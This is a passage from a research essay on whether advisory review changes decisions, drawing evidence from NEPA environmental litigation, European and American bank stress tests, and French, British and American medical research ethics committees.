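Such cases could be common. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) estimates that agencies wrote roughly 2,560 environmental assessments a year between 2001 and 2013, against about 239 final EISs. But nobody keeps a central count of the assessments, or of the ones that rely on mitigation, so the size of the effect is unknown. The Danish pig farms show that it is also hard to judge from applications alone. A farmer who wanted 400 units and applied for 249 has made a large concession, while one who wanted 255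 has made almost none, yet their applications look the same.

The incentive Karkkainen describes depends on the full study being slow and expensive. If the study took three months, the highway agency might as well write one and fill all 12 acres, since NEPA would allow that. Reforms that speed up EISs could weaken one way review protects the environment, though they would also give agencies less reason to skip useful work such as fire prevention.

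### New specialists inside the agencies

Biber argues on Legal Planet that NEPA works partly by bringing new specialists into agencies. The argument rests on political scientist Serge Taylor's study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service in the law's early years, and Australian research gives it some independent support. Gronow's doctoral thesis, *Forcing action* (2018), concludes that the steps of the assessment procedure and the large amounts of information it generates have little influence on decisions, and that the capacity and experience of the design team and the assessment specialists matter most. Some interviewees described a gulf between the two groups, with environmental staff complaining that the engineers didn't understand and engineers complaining that the environmentalists were holding them back. Employing specialists is evidently not enough if they work apart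 from the people who draw the plans.

It is also hard to separate the specialists' influence from that of the courts. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) cites a dissertation that found Army Corps staff put more than twice as much effort into statements for controversial projects as into others. Corps districts that had faced NEPA lawsuits also put in significantly more effort than average. The scientists may have changed the agency's values, but lawsuits seem to have influenced how much work they were given.

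### How a procedural law came to stop projects

NEPA does not mention judicial review, and Bennon and Wilson report that nobody raised it in the congressional debates. Opponents of federal projects sued anyway. In a 1971 case about the Atomic Energy Commission's rules for nuclear plants, a federal appeals court held that judges could closely examine whether an agency had followed NEPA's procedures, but could not substitute their own judgement for the agency's. The same year, another court halted the Gillham Dam in Arkansas because the Army Corps had not properly assessed the alternatives. By March 1973, opponents had filed 363 NEPA lawsuits and judges had issued 51 injunctions to stop work.

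So courts have been able to halt projects over inadequate NEPA reviews almost from the start. This power is limited, because an agency that loses in court can fix its study and approve the same project. But fixing the study can take years, and an injunction can end a project if a private company loses its financing or a public project loses its political support in the meantime.

The threat of a lawsuit also influences agencies that nobody has sued yet. Judges have tended to defer to agencies on subjects that the EIS covered and have been much stricter about subjects it left out. Opponents therefore looked for gaps, and agencies filled them in advance, which is known as "litigation proofing". Most of the 423 statements that state highway departments drafted in the summer of 1971 had fewer than 15 pages, while statements for disputed projects now often run to thousands of pages.

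The threat of a lawsuit can produce a lot of paperwork without changing the project, as litigation proofing shows. But it can also change the project, since one way to avoid a lawsuit is to give the likely plaintiffs some of what they want. Bennon and Wilson quote an early assessment that officials responded positively to commenters because they could cause delay, especially when inflation was high and every month added to the cost.

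### Two very different lawsuit rates

Ruple and Race examined 1,499 federal court cases from 2001 to 2013 and found that opponents had sued over about one NEPA decision in 450. Bennon and Wilson looked at 355 large transport and energy projects whose final environmental impact statements came out between 2010 and 2018. Opponents had sued over 28 percent of them before development, including nearly two-thirds of the solar projects, 50 percent of the pipelines, 38 percent of the wind farms and 31 percent of the transmission lines. Of those disputes, 89 percent included a NEPA claim, so about one project in four faced such a claim.

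Both figures can be right because they describe different sets of decisions. For example, a government might make 45,000 NEPA decisions a year, 200 of them about large projects. If opponents sued over 50 of the large projects and 50 of the other decisions, they would have challenged one decision in 450 overall, but one large project in four. Most real NEPA decisions are categorical exclusions for routine actions, which people rarely challenge in court.

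The "one in 450" figure is also a rough estimate, because no one counts all NEPA decisions. Ruple and Race used the number of EISs to estimate a total of about 51,300 a year. They also cite an estimate by other scholars that comes to about 145,000 a year for a partly different period. With that total, the rate would be closer to one in 1,250.

The litigation rate for comparable projects matters more than the average rate in judging whether review is purely advisory. The manager of a big solar farm has good reason to expect a lawsuit and to design the project with one in mind. An official approving a minor repair has almost no reason to expect one, so for that official NEPA is close to purely advisory.

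Plaintiffs also win often enough for the threat to be serious. Ruple and Race cite figures showing that environmental groups won 35 percent of their NEPA cases in district courts and 27 percent on appeal, while other plaintiffs won 16 and 14 percent. They infer that environmental groups pick strong cases because they have little money. They also found that agencies that spent less time on their EISs faced lawsuits at a higher rate, and they warn that strict deadlines could bring more litigation. They may be right, but the type of project could also explain the pattern. The Federal Highway Administration spends longer than average on its EISs and faces only 30 percent as many lawsuits as its share of EISs would predict. Its thoroughness may protect it, or roads may provoke less determined opposition than logging does.

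### What the delay costs

Between 2010 and 2017, the median EIS took 3.6 years from the first public notice to the decision, according to government figures that Ruple and Race cite. The mean was 4.5 years, and a quarter of the statements took more than 6. An EIS typically costs between $250,000 and $2 million, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a large project for several years.

Not all of that time is due to NEPA. The time counted for an EIS can include waits for money, for another permit or for a new governor's decision. *Mission Impossible*, by Kørnøv, Christensen and Nielsen, reports that the Danish assessments took about 22 months on average, and up to two and a half years for infrastructure. The projects and legal systems differ too much for the gap between the two countries to show how much time American litigation adds.

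Delay can harm the environment as well as the developer. Solar farms had the highest lawsuit rate in Bennon and Wilson's data, and while one is delayed, other power stations, many burning gas or coal, supply the electricity. Some of the lawsuits may have led to better sites, but a count of acres saved during review would include those sites as a benefit of NEPA and leave out the extra emissions. The data also don't show that lawsuits caused projects to be cancelled. Energy sectors with more private money had more litigation and more cancellations than transport, but more of their projects were also completed.

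### Weaker courts since 2025

Two changes within a few months of each other in 2025 reduced the pressure on US agencies. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide NEPA regulations, which left each agency to follow its own procedures. Then, on May 29, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*.

The case was about a proposed railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency, had written an EIS and approved the line. An appeals court overturned the approval in 2023, partly because the EIS had not fully examined the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil at the other end. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. According to *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring,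 the Court held that NEPA does not require agencies to review the effects of such "upstream" and "downstream" projects. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of the justices, called deference the "bedrock principle" of judicial review under NEPA. According to Mondaq's *How Much Deference to Agency NEPA Decisions After Seven County*, he complained that intrusive rulings had slowed or blocked projects and made agencies afraid of litigation.

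The decision also makes a mistake less likely to stop a project. Bloomberg Law's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* predicts that more projects will go ahead even when a court finds an error, because the judge can send the study back for more work without cancelling the approval in the meantime.

The appeals courts' 2025 record suggests that the *Seven County* ruling had a quick effect. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner counted the year's decisions in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, and their figures imply that agencies won 11 of 19 cases outright before the ruling and 11 of 12 after it, with a partial win in the twelfth. If the ruling had made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The mix of cases also changed. The Department of Agriculture, which lost or partly lost four of its seven cases that year, was the defendant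 in six of the earlier cases and only one of the later ones.

Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026) reports that only three lower courts had cancelled an agency's action between the *Seven County* ruling and March 2026. *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges have extended the same deference to the shorter environmental assessments. But judges had already grown reluctant to cancel approvals. All three 2025 appeals in which the remedy was the deciding issue predate *Seven County*, and in each the court left the approval in place.

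Bloomberg Government found no sign that the ruling had slowed opponents' lawsuits, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's *NEPA Narrowed* (2025) predicts that some of the risk will move to state and local law. Even a lawsuit that is likely to fail can take up a developer's time, so the pressure on developers has weakened but not disappeared.

This evidence is about judges and does not show whether agencies now change their projects less, which is what the ruling could reveal about advisory review without strong court enforcement. If fear of the courts caused most of the changes, agencies should soon add fewer safeguards and make fewer concessions. If the agencies' own specialists caused them, the effect should fade slowly, and only if agencies let those specialists go. *Seven County's Legacy Still Unwritten A Year Later* (Goldberg, May 2026) reported that cautious businesses had left the ruling's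 effect on development untested. The measured reductions in land use and pollution from oil and gas fields all date from the years of stricter courts, so they may overstate what the same review would achieve today.

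## Do stress tests change banks when no bank can fail them?

Researchers who study environmental review can rarely find similar projects that nobody reviewed. Banking offers better comparisons because supervisors often stress-test large banks and leave out smaller ones. Some of these tests have no pass mark, so supervisors question a bank closely without reaching a verdict that could block its plans. Several studies have found that banks behaved differently afterwards. But the supervisors also hold legal powers over the banks, so the studies cannot show what the same questions would achieve without those powers.

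### How a stress test runs

A stress test projects how much each bank would lose, and how much capital it would have left, in a scenario such as a three-year recession with rising unemployment and falling house prices. Capital is the shareholders' stake in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve makes the projections with its own models. In the European Union, banks make their own, using a common scenario and the rules of the European Banking Authority (EBA). *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny on banks' risk-taking* (Kok, Müller and Pancaro, 2019) describes how the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, then checks those projections. ECB staff compare them with the results of their own models and with other banks' figures. When a projection differs too much, they send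 the bank a "flag", and the bank must change the figure or justify it. There are three rounds over several months. In the last round, the ECB can tell a bank to accept the supervisors' view if its explanation is not good enough.

Suppose a bank projects €2 billion of losses on its business loans and the ECB's model gives €3 billion. The ECB can make the bank raise its figure, which lowers its projected capital. But the test itself does not require the bank to make safer loans, and whether the bank chooses to is what matters for judging advisory review.

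### Tests that banks could fail

For most of the 2010s, the American tests came with a form of blocking power. The Federal Reserve reviewed large banks' plans for dividends and share buybacks alongside their stress test results, and it could object to a plan because the bank would run short of capital in the test scenario or because its risk management was poor. After an objection, a bank could not raise its payouts without permission. In March 2014, the Fed objected to Citigroup's plan to increase its quarterly dividend from 1 cent a share to 5 cents and buy back $6.4 billion of stock. Citigroup had enough capital to pass, but the Fed was dissatisfied with how the bank projected its losses, and the dividend stayed at 1 cent for another year.

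The early European tests also had a pass mark, and some banks that passed soon needed rescuing. In July 2010, 7 of 91 banks failed, but Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed. In November, Ireland had to accept an €85 billion rescue package, largely because of its banks, and by the end of the year the state was taking control of Allied Irish. In July 2011, 8 of 90 banks failed. Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, passed with a capital ratio of 10.4 percent in the adverse scenario, against a pass mark of 5 percent. In October, Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and three governments agreed to guarantee the rest of the group's borrowing.

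The tests had missed the main dangers. They allowed for few losses on government bonds that banks planned to hold until repayment, at a time when investors doubted that Greece would repay. They also measured capital, whereas Dexia's immediate problem was that it could no longer borrow enough to fund itself. Publishing a wrong result can do more harm than publishing nothing, because a weak bank can show a pass to worried lenders.

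Supervisors made two main changes. Late in 2011, the EBA told large banks to reach a capital ratio of 9 percent after valuing their government bonds at market prices. It estimated the total shortfall at about €115 billion, compared with €2.5 billion in the July test. In 2014, before the ECB took over supervision of the largest euro-area banks, examiners checked the value of loans on 130 banks' books and used the corrected figures in the stress test.

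The 2016 test dropped the pass mark. The ECB used the results in its annual review of each bank, as one of several inputs to the bank's "capital guidance", the extra capital that the ECB expects a bank to hold but does not legally require.

### What banks did after the 2016 test

*The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (Kok, Müller and colleagues, 2021) uses confidential ECB data to study the 2016 exercise. Of the 93 tested banks under the ECB's supervision, 63 had complete enough records to use, and the paper compares them with 69 untested banks. Its difference-in-differences analysis compares the four quarters of 2015 with the four quarters of 2017, leaving out 2016, when the test took place.

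They measured credit risk by "risk-weight density", the average risk weight across everything a bank has lent. Bank rules give each loan or bond a weight according to its risk, from zero for most euro-area government bonds to 100 percent or more for many business loans. Tested banks averaged 43.7 percent before the test, according to the researchers' summary on VoxEU. Afterwards their density fell by 4.2 percentage points relative to the untested banks, about a tenth of the starting level.

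The average tested bank had €287 billion in assets and the average untested one €8.8 billion, so density in the two groups could have diverged for reasons unrelated to the test. The researchers showed that density had been falling at similar rates in both groups during 2015. They also repeated the analysis without the smallest untested banks and the largest tested ones. The estimated effect stayed between 3.0 and 5.5 points, though it was no longer statistically significant when only the 15 smallest tested banks remained.

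Tested banks seem to have lowered their density in a less impressive way, mostly by adding safe assets rather than getting rid of risky ones, though the study's estimates are imprecise. For example, a hypothetical bank with €100 billion of loans and a density of 44 percent could buy €10.5 billion of government bonds with a weight of zero. Its density would fall 4.2 points to 39.8 percent, but it would still have all its risky loans. Two measures of how likely banks were to default also improved after the test, but the share of bad loans and the ratio of capital to total assets did not change significantly.

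Monetary policy may also explain part of the fall. The ECB was buying bonds on a large scale in those years, which increased banks' deposits at the central bank, and these also have a weight of zero. The researchers controlled for each bank's share of liquid assets, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all.

### Questions, capital and publicity

Kok and colleagues also found that tested banks with more than the median number of flags cut their density by 5.6 points more than other tested banks. Comparing only tested banks, which avoids the problem of the small untested ones, gave a gap of 4 points. Each extra round of questions was associated with a further fall of about 2.5 points, but this association disappeared after controlling for the number of flags.

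The ECB did not hand out flags at random, so the heavily questioned banks may have differed in other ways. The researchers found no link between a bank's risk before the test and the number of flags it received, which is evidence against the most obvious difference, that these banks were riskier and had more room to improve. The result also held after controlling for size, loan growth and reliance on internal models. A bank with poor projections may still have been about to overhaul its risk management anyway.

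Higher capital guidance and publicity had no similar effect. Banks whose capital guidance rose by more than the median did not reduce risk significantly more than the others, and banks whose individual results the EBA published did not reduce it significantly more than the smaller tested banks, whose results mostly stayed confidential. The publicity result fits the American insurance reviews, in which public criticism rarely led insurers to lower their rates. But each group had only about 30 banks, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Kok and colleagues also acknowledge that it was not well designed to test publicity. The published results cover every kind of risk, while the study measured only credit risk.

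Kok, Müller and colleagues (2023) add in the journal version of the paper that the questioning worked only at banks that already had a strong risk management culture. This suggests that the supervisors' questions helped employees who already wanted to be careful, much as environmental review may help fisheries scientists at a dam-building agency.

American research gives capital a larger role. Acharya, Berger and Roman, cited by Kok and colleagues, found that tested banks in the United States charged more for loans and lent less, especially to risky borrowers, and attributed this to higher capital. Pierret and Steri concluded that higher capital requirements on their own encouraged banks to take more risk, and that supervisors' scrutiny counteracted this. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner found no evidence that banks had changed their portfolios. Unlike the 2016 European test, the American tests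 had direct consequences for capital, which could explain why capital seems to matter more in the United States.

### A test of cyber defences

In March 2023, the ECB announced that it would test how well banks could recover from a serious cyberattack, and it ran the test in 2024. All 109 banks under its direct supervision answered a 395-item questionnaire. Inspectors also visited 28 of them, which had to show that they could restore their systems from backups. The ECB promised that the test would have no direct effect on capital guidance, and it published no results for individual banks.

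*Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the ECB and the Bank for International Settlements, used data on 96 of the banks. Their spending on IT security was about 45 percent higher in 2023 and 2024 than in 2019 to 2021, after allowing for changes in their finances. This is a before-and-after comparison, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act is a strong rival explanation for the increase. The Act, which imposes binding rules on banks' IT security, came into force in January 2023, two months before the ECB's announcement, and banks had two years to comply.

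Every bank took the test, so the researchers had no untested group for comparison. Instead, they predicted how much each bank would spend, given its finances and exposure to attacks, and called the half that fell furthest short of its prediction in 2020 and 2021 "laggards". After the announcement, laggards' spending rose by 81 percent relative to the other banks. The researchers found no sign that the two groups had been diverging beforehand.

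Part of that 81 percent is probably a statistical artefact. If researchers select banks because their spending was unusually low in two years, some of those banks will return to normal spending whatever supervisors do. The prediction formula makes this more likely because it adjusts for each bank's own average spending, and so tends to select banks whose spending had temporarily dipped. The pattern appears in the figures for IT security as a share of IT running costs.

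| Group | 2019–2021 | 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Laggards | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Other banks | 12.6% | 9.2% |

The test may have pushed the lagging banks up, but it is hard to see why it would have pushed the others down. The binding rules could also have required more of the banks that had furthest to go.

The researchers' evidence that supervisors' scrutiny caused the increase is mixed. Among banks that received many serious findings or many queries about their data, laggards raised spending by about 90 percent relative to other banks. Among banks that received fewer of either, the figure was about 21 percent and not statistically significant. But when the researchers divided the banks by serious findings alone, the estimates were about 96 percent and 80 percent, which are too close to show that the findings mattered. The supervisors' findings also date from 2024, so they cannot have caused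 the spending in 2023.

Abidi and colleagues report that laggard status was unrelated to the ECB's overall rating of a bank, which helps reconcile their results with the finding about risk culture. A generally well-run bank could still have neglected its cyber defences, and such a bank may respond best to hard questions.

### Climate tests with opposite results

Climate stress tests are even closer to pure advice. From July 2020 to April 2021, the French supervisor, the ACPR, ran a pilot exercise that it described as voluntary, with nine banking groups and 15 insurance groups. The banks projected their losses up to 2050 under three scenarios, based mainly on different paths for the price of carbon, and supervisors discussed the projections with each bank. No bank could fail, the results had no effect on capital requirements, and the ACPR published nothing about individual banks.

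*Climate stress tests, bank lending, and the transition to the carbon-neutral economy* (Fuchs, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,673 large loans to French companies between 2015 and 2023. Participating banks had arranged 44 percent of them, and foreign banks or other French banks had arranged the rest. The study compared lending before and after the exercise began, by participating and non-participating banks, to companies with high and low emissions. The comparison by emissions, which standard difference-in-differences would not include, keeps a change in participating banks' lending to every company from counting as an effect of the exercise.

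Participating banks increased their lending to high emitters by 38 percent and charged them about 0.16 percentage points more in interest. The borrowers became more likely to set emissions targets and used more renewable energy, but their total emissions did not fall. Banks also mentioned climate scenarios more often in calls with investors and made more loans for green purposes. The exercise seems to have changed what bankers knew, what they talked about and how they priced loans, without any measurable benefit to the climate by 2023.

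The timing makes the 38 percent less certain. The exercise began a few months into the Covid-19 pandemic, when large French banks might have supported big French manufacturers and energy companies more than foreign banks did. Fuchs and colleagues controlled for conditions in each industry each year and report that the pandemic does not explain their results. Those controls would not fully remove the effect of any extra loyalty French banks had to particular customers.

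The ECB ran its own climate stress test in 2022, also without capital consequences or published results for individual banks. Gschossmann, Kok and De Cicco, in *Bank lending implications of climate stress tests* (2025), found that participating banks cut credit to high-emission industries compared with banks that did not take part, and that smaller borrowers lost more credit.

So one exercise apparently led banks to lend more to polluting companies and the other led them to lend less. Both findings could be right, because the French study covers large loans to large companies, which banks may have judged able to adapt, while the ECB study includes small firms. Together, the studies show that a review can influence decisions without anyone being able to predict the direction. A supervisor who wanted safer banks might welcome either response, since charging more for a risk and avoiding it are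 both reasonable, but a campaigner who wanted lower emissions would welcome only the reduced lending.

### Advice from someone who can punish later

All these supervisors had backstop powers. The ECB can demand more capital, restrict dividends and, in extreme cases, withdraw a bank's licence. It promised that the cyber test would not directly affect capital guidance, but each bank's findings still went into the annual review. Abidi and colleagues write that serious weaknesses could lead to higher capital requirements later, which made the exercise "a credible threat". They also say that the 2016 study could not fully separate the effect of scrutiny from the effect of banks' fear of extra capital requirements. Fuchs and colleagues concluded from conversations with policymakers that the French exercise was "effectively mandatory" for the nine banks.

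Banks know that a supervisor's request usually comes with pressure to comply. In March 2020, the ECB issued a nonbinding recommendation that banks pay no dividends during the first months of the pandemic, and nearly all the banks complied.

There is some evidence that fear of higher capital requirements was not the main cause in 2016. If it had been, the banks with the thinnest cushions above their requirements should have reacted most to the test, but Kok and colleagues found no significant difference between them and other banks. A bank may also want to stay on good terms with a supervisor that returns every year and whose approval it needs for many other things, but nobody has measured that motive.

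The untested banks in 2016 also had supervisors, mostly national authorities, who could raise their capital requirements. The main difference between the groups was that one also went through the test, so the 4.2 points are an estimate of what close examination adds when supervisors already have the power to punish. No bank in the study was examined by reviewers without that power, so the result cannot show how a company would respond to them. It does suggest that the power alone is not enough, and that supervisors get more from banks when they also ask detailed questions.

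### How banks flatter their projections

When banks make their own projections, they have an incentive to make them look good. Kok, Müller and Pancaro looked for evidence of this among 85 banks that took both the 2014 and the 2016 tests. The banks whose losses would have risen most because of the new scenario also changed their models most in the direction of lower losses. The researchers treat this as a sign of gaming, with caveats. For example, their analysis did not account for each bank's starting default rates, which affect later losses.

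Banks may also rearrange their assets before a test. *Gaming the test*, by Cuzzola, Barbieri and Hałaj, compared tested and untested banks around the 2021 and 2023 EU-wide exercises. According to Central Banking's *ECB study finds banks window-dressing before stress tests*, it found that lower-ranked banks moved risky assets beforehand to look more resilient. Anticipating the test in this way is unhelpful if the assets come back afterwards.

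Window-dressing could also distort the 2016 results. The 2018 test started from banks' balance sheets at the end of 2017, so some of the risk reduction measured in 2017 might have been preparation for it. But the gap between tested and untested banks had already opened by the first quarter of 2017, so preparation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A test can therefore make banks somewhat safer while giving a misleading picture of how safe they are. Kok and colleagues write on VoxEU that their findings do not show how accurately the test measured banks' risks. They suggest that supervisors could make the projections themselves, as the Federal Reserve does, and still question the banks during and after the exercise.

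### The American tests since 2025

The Federal Reserve gave up most of its power to object to dividend plans in 2019 and 2020. Since then, the stress test has helped set each large bank's "stress capital buffer", extra capital that increases with the bank's projected losses. A bank that falls below its total requirement faces automatic limits on dividends, buybacks and bonuses. The test covers banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets. Its consequences are still much more direct than those of the European test.

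The Fed is now changing how it makes the projections. In November 2025, the Board proposed a rule, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (Federal Reserve, 2025), and asked for public comment on its models and scenarios and on changes to the capital buffer rule. On February 4, 2026, it voted to keep existing buffers until 2027, when it can calculate new ones from models that take the comments into account (Federal Reserve, 2026). The 2026 test therefore went ahead without resetting any bank's buffer.

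Publishing the models lets outsiders find mistakes in them, which banks have good reason to want when the results determine how much capital they must hold. Publication also lets banks work out which assets the models treat too leniently and buy more of them, and the European evidence on window-dressing suggests that some would.

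## Do researchers change their studies when a panel can only advise?

The supervisors who ran the bank stress tests all had power over the banks, but in medical research some panels could stop a study while others could only comment on it. In the United States, most research on people needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), an ethics committee usually attached to a hospital or university. An IRB can usually block a study, so it is a useful comparison for the panels that could only advise.

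### What panels with a veto ask for

*Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* followed two studies that researchers submitted to 35 IRBs, 19 for one study and 16 for the other. Fifteen boards asked for changes to the consent documents, which explain the study to patients and record their agreement. Only four asked for changes to the protocol, the plan for who takes part and what happens to them. Of the 65 changes boards wanted in the consent documents, 23 concerned readability, grammar or usage.

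The boards also disagreed with each other. Eleven of the 19 that received the first study made no requests. Some of them may have had little left to correct, because the coordinating hospital's board had already made 19 requests, while the boards at other sites made 10 or fewer each. But if the number of requests depends so much on the board, it is a poor guide to how many flaws a study had.

Some panels intervene more in study design. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* reports that an ethics committee in Thailand commented on research methods in over 90 percent of clinical studies and on sample size in about half. According to *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military*, a military board required 190 protocol revisions across 134 of the 302 proposals it approved. A third of the revisions added precautions for soldiers who volunteer.

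Panels rarely reject studies outright. The Israeli board rejected 19 of 329 proposals. An Italian committee rejected 20 of 822 and sent 374 back for revision, mostly over legal paperwork, consent and privacy, according to *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity*. These panels influence studies mostly by requesting revisions, which researchers make because they cannot start without approval. All these figures count what panels asked for, and do not show whether patients were safer or what the researchers would have corrected on their own.

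### French committees that sponsors could overrule

In December 1988, France passed a law that sent every biomedical study on people to a regional ethics committee. When a committee gave an unfavourable opinion, it passed the file to the medicines agency or the health ministry, and the sponsor (the company or institution behind the study) had to wait two months. Only the agency or the ministry could forbid the study, and if neither did, the sponsor could go ahead (Huriet, 2001, *Fonctionnement des comités consultatifs de protection des personnes dans la recherche biomédicale*, a report to the French Senate).

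Sponsors seldom had to decide whether to proceed despite an unfavourable opinion. Between 1997 and 1999, 38 committees gave 3,486 favourable opinions, 2,309 favourable with reservations and 100 unfavourable. Most of the reservations concerned incomplete documents for participants, unclear risks, weak arguments that patients would benefit, or missing details such as the number of patients.

*The activity of French Research Ethics Committees and characteristics of biomedical research* (Decullier, Lhéritier and Chapuis, 2005) gives the clearest evidence of how researchers responded. It covers 976 protocols that 25 committees approved in 1994. The committees had passed 31 percent without changes and sent 57 percent back for major revision. Since the sample contains only protocols that eventually won approval, the researchers in that 57 percent presumably made most of the requested changes. About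 46 percent of the points the committees raised concerned patient information or consent, so French advisers had much the same concerns as American boards with a veto.

The same records show that researchers also submitted their own amendments after approval, and these dealt much more with design.

| Subject | Points committees raised before approval | Changes researchers proposed after approval |
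|---|---|---|
| Patient information | 399 of 1,438 | 76 of 875 |
| Who could take part | 116 of 1,438 | 143 of 875 |
| Number of participants | 71 of 1,438 | 156 of 875 |

Researchers proposed changing the number of participants more than twice as often as committees questioned it. Some may have been reacting to earlier comments, but most were probably responding to practical matters such as slow recruitment. Anyone who judged the committees' influence by comparing the first protocol with the finished study would credit them with all of these changes.

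French ethics committees could not block a study, but researchers had three reasons to comply that had nothing to do with the quality of the advice. First, revising was quicker. A protocol that needed major changes took a median of 48 days to get approved, while an unfavourable opinion meant a two-month wait on top of the committee's own deliberations. Second, the law required researchers to tell every prospective participant what the committee had concluded, and few patients would volunteer for a study that an ethics committee had opposed. Third, an unfavourable opinion sent the file to officials who could ban the study.

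Of the 1,143 files that Decullier and colleagues started with, sponsors withdrew 48 (about 4 percent) before approval, and committees rejected 16. At the Cochin hospital's committee in Paris, 16 of 402 files, also 4 percent, dropped out between 2000 and 2004. *La transformation des comités consultatifs de protection des personnes* (d'Autume, Roussille and Aballéa, 2005), a report by the government's social affairs inspectorate, treats such cases as projects that sponsors abandoned after the committee's comments, though some sponsors may have run out of money.

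### Why the French refused so little

By the early 2000s, the committees opposed only about 1 percent of new studies. d'Autume and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The committees' informal advice may have fixed or discouraged bad projects, the projects may already have been good enough because several other bodies had checked them, or the committees may not have been strict enough.

The inspectors found some evidence that committees were too lenient. In 2002, the health ministry and the medicines agency suspended 52 studies over serious problems that the committees had not raised. At a refusal rate of 1.1 percent, the committees would have opposed only about 25 of the roughly 2,300 new studies they reviewed that year. Sponsors could also choose among the committees in their region, and critics joked about a guide to the most accommodating ones, like the Gault-Millau restaurant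 guide.

Huriet found that researchers often consulted a committee informally while still drafting, so some of its influence never appeared in a formal opinion. This made the committee better at advising but worse at judging projects, because members would find it hard to oppose a project they had helped to write.

Researchers also did not always make the changes they had agreed to. d'Autume and colleagues heard that some gave participants information sheets without the corrections the committee had required. The medicines agency rarely inspected studies, but when it did, 78 percent of its observations concerned information and consent, including missing consent forms and forms that the investigator had signed for the patient. The committees could not have known about these problems, and one complained to Huriet that it never heard what happened after it gave its opinions. Transport accident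 investigators, by contrast, often track their recommendations.

Advice could also move a study elsewhere. In late 2004, French patient groups objected to trials that would give a new type of HIV drug to untreated patients with badly weakened immune systems. The committee that had approved one of the trials defended its decision. In March 2005, France's National AIDS Council recommended starting with patients at an earlier stage of the disease. One of the three companies developing such drugs then withdrew its trial from France, Germany and Spain. According to a press report the inspectors quote, health agencies, ethics bodies and activists in those countries resisted too much. Reviewers were not solely responsible for the withdrawal, and it may have protected only patients in those three countries.

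The 2004 reform turned the committees' advice into a veto, since sponsors could no longer start a study after an unfavourable opinion. According to a report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, substantial changes to a study already under way also needed the committee's agreement. The reform would have made a good natural experiment, but nobody seems to have compared what sponsors changed before and after it, or counted how many had previously started studies despite an unfavourable opinion. Even the number of refusals is in doubt, since the 198 that the ministry recorded for 1998 alone are hard to reconcile with the 100 that Huriet's 38 committees reported for three years.

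### Patients who review consent forms

Researchers in Britain can ask FAST-R, a group of patients and carers, to comment on their documents. The reviewers only suggest changes. *How to make study documents clear and relevant* is one of the few studies of advisory panels that checked what happened to the suggestions. The reviewers suggested changes to 97 of 99 documents, with an average of 14 suggestions on each information sheet. Researchers adopted more of the suggestions on information sheets than on most other documents. Consent forms received few suggestions, and researchers adopted about half of them.

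Researchers probably accepted many of these changes because rewording a leaflet takes little work and helps with recruitment, and because an ethics committee with a veto was likely to read the same leaflet. There was no sign that they anticipated the review by writing better first drafts. Later documents contained slightly more jargon, and the reviewers suggested more changes to them, though the reviewers may have become more demanding.

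### Gene therapy after a committee lost its veto

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) is the clearest case of a panel that went from approving studies to advising on them. It reviewed gene therapy, which treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells, for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. New kinds of gene therapy trial needed the RAC's approval until October 1997. NIH then dropped the requirement, partly because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, already reviewed the same trials.

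NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), a working group report, describes the system that followed. Researchers still had to send in their protocols, and the RAC discussed about 10 percent of them in public. But they could enrol patients as soon as the FDA, an IRB and a local biosafety committee had agreed, even if the RAC had not yet held its discussion. A footnote in the NIH minutes of the RAC's December 1999 meeting warns that the committee's recommendations "should not be considered as final or accepted".

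These rules covered only research that used NIH money or took place at institutions that received it. A company working entirely outside that system could submit a trial voluntarily, and the review would then be almost purely advisory. Nobody seems to have published how many companies did so or whether they changed anything afterwards. The effect of the RAC's advice on the trials it discussed is also unmeasured.

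In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, the first death that investigators directly attributed to gene therapy. The FDA halted the trial immediately and two others the next month. NIH, which had no legal power to halt a trial, wrote to about 70 researchers using similar methods to ask for their safety data. The inquiries showed that many researchers and sponsors had not reported serious adverse events to NIH when they happened, or had marked the reports confidential. BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999) put the number of unreported patient deaths at six or more.

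The loss of the veto may not explain why researchers failed to report adverse events to NIH. The working group thought the change had led researchers to see the RAC's recommendations as unimportant, but reporting adverse events was a rule, not a recommendation, and researchers had other reasons to break it. NIH wanted to hear at once about every serious event, while the FDA required urgent reports only of serious events that were unexpected and related to the treatment, so some researchers may have thought that following the FDA's rules was enough. The FDA also had to keep the reports it received confidential, whereas NIH could make them public, so a company that feared bad publicity had a reason to tell only the FDA. The working group did not compare reporting before and after the 1997 change, so we can't tell whether it got worse.

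Gelsinger's death is weak evidence for a veto in any case. Every such trial already needed clearance from three bodies that could refuse it.

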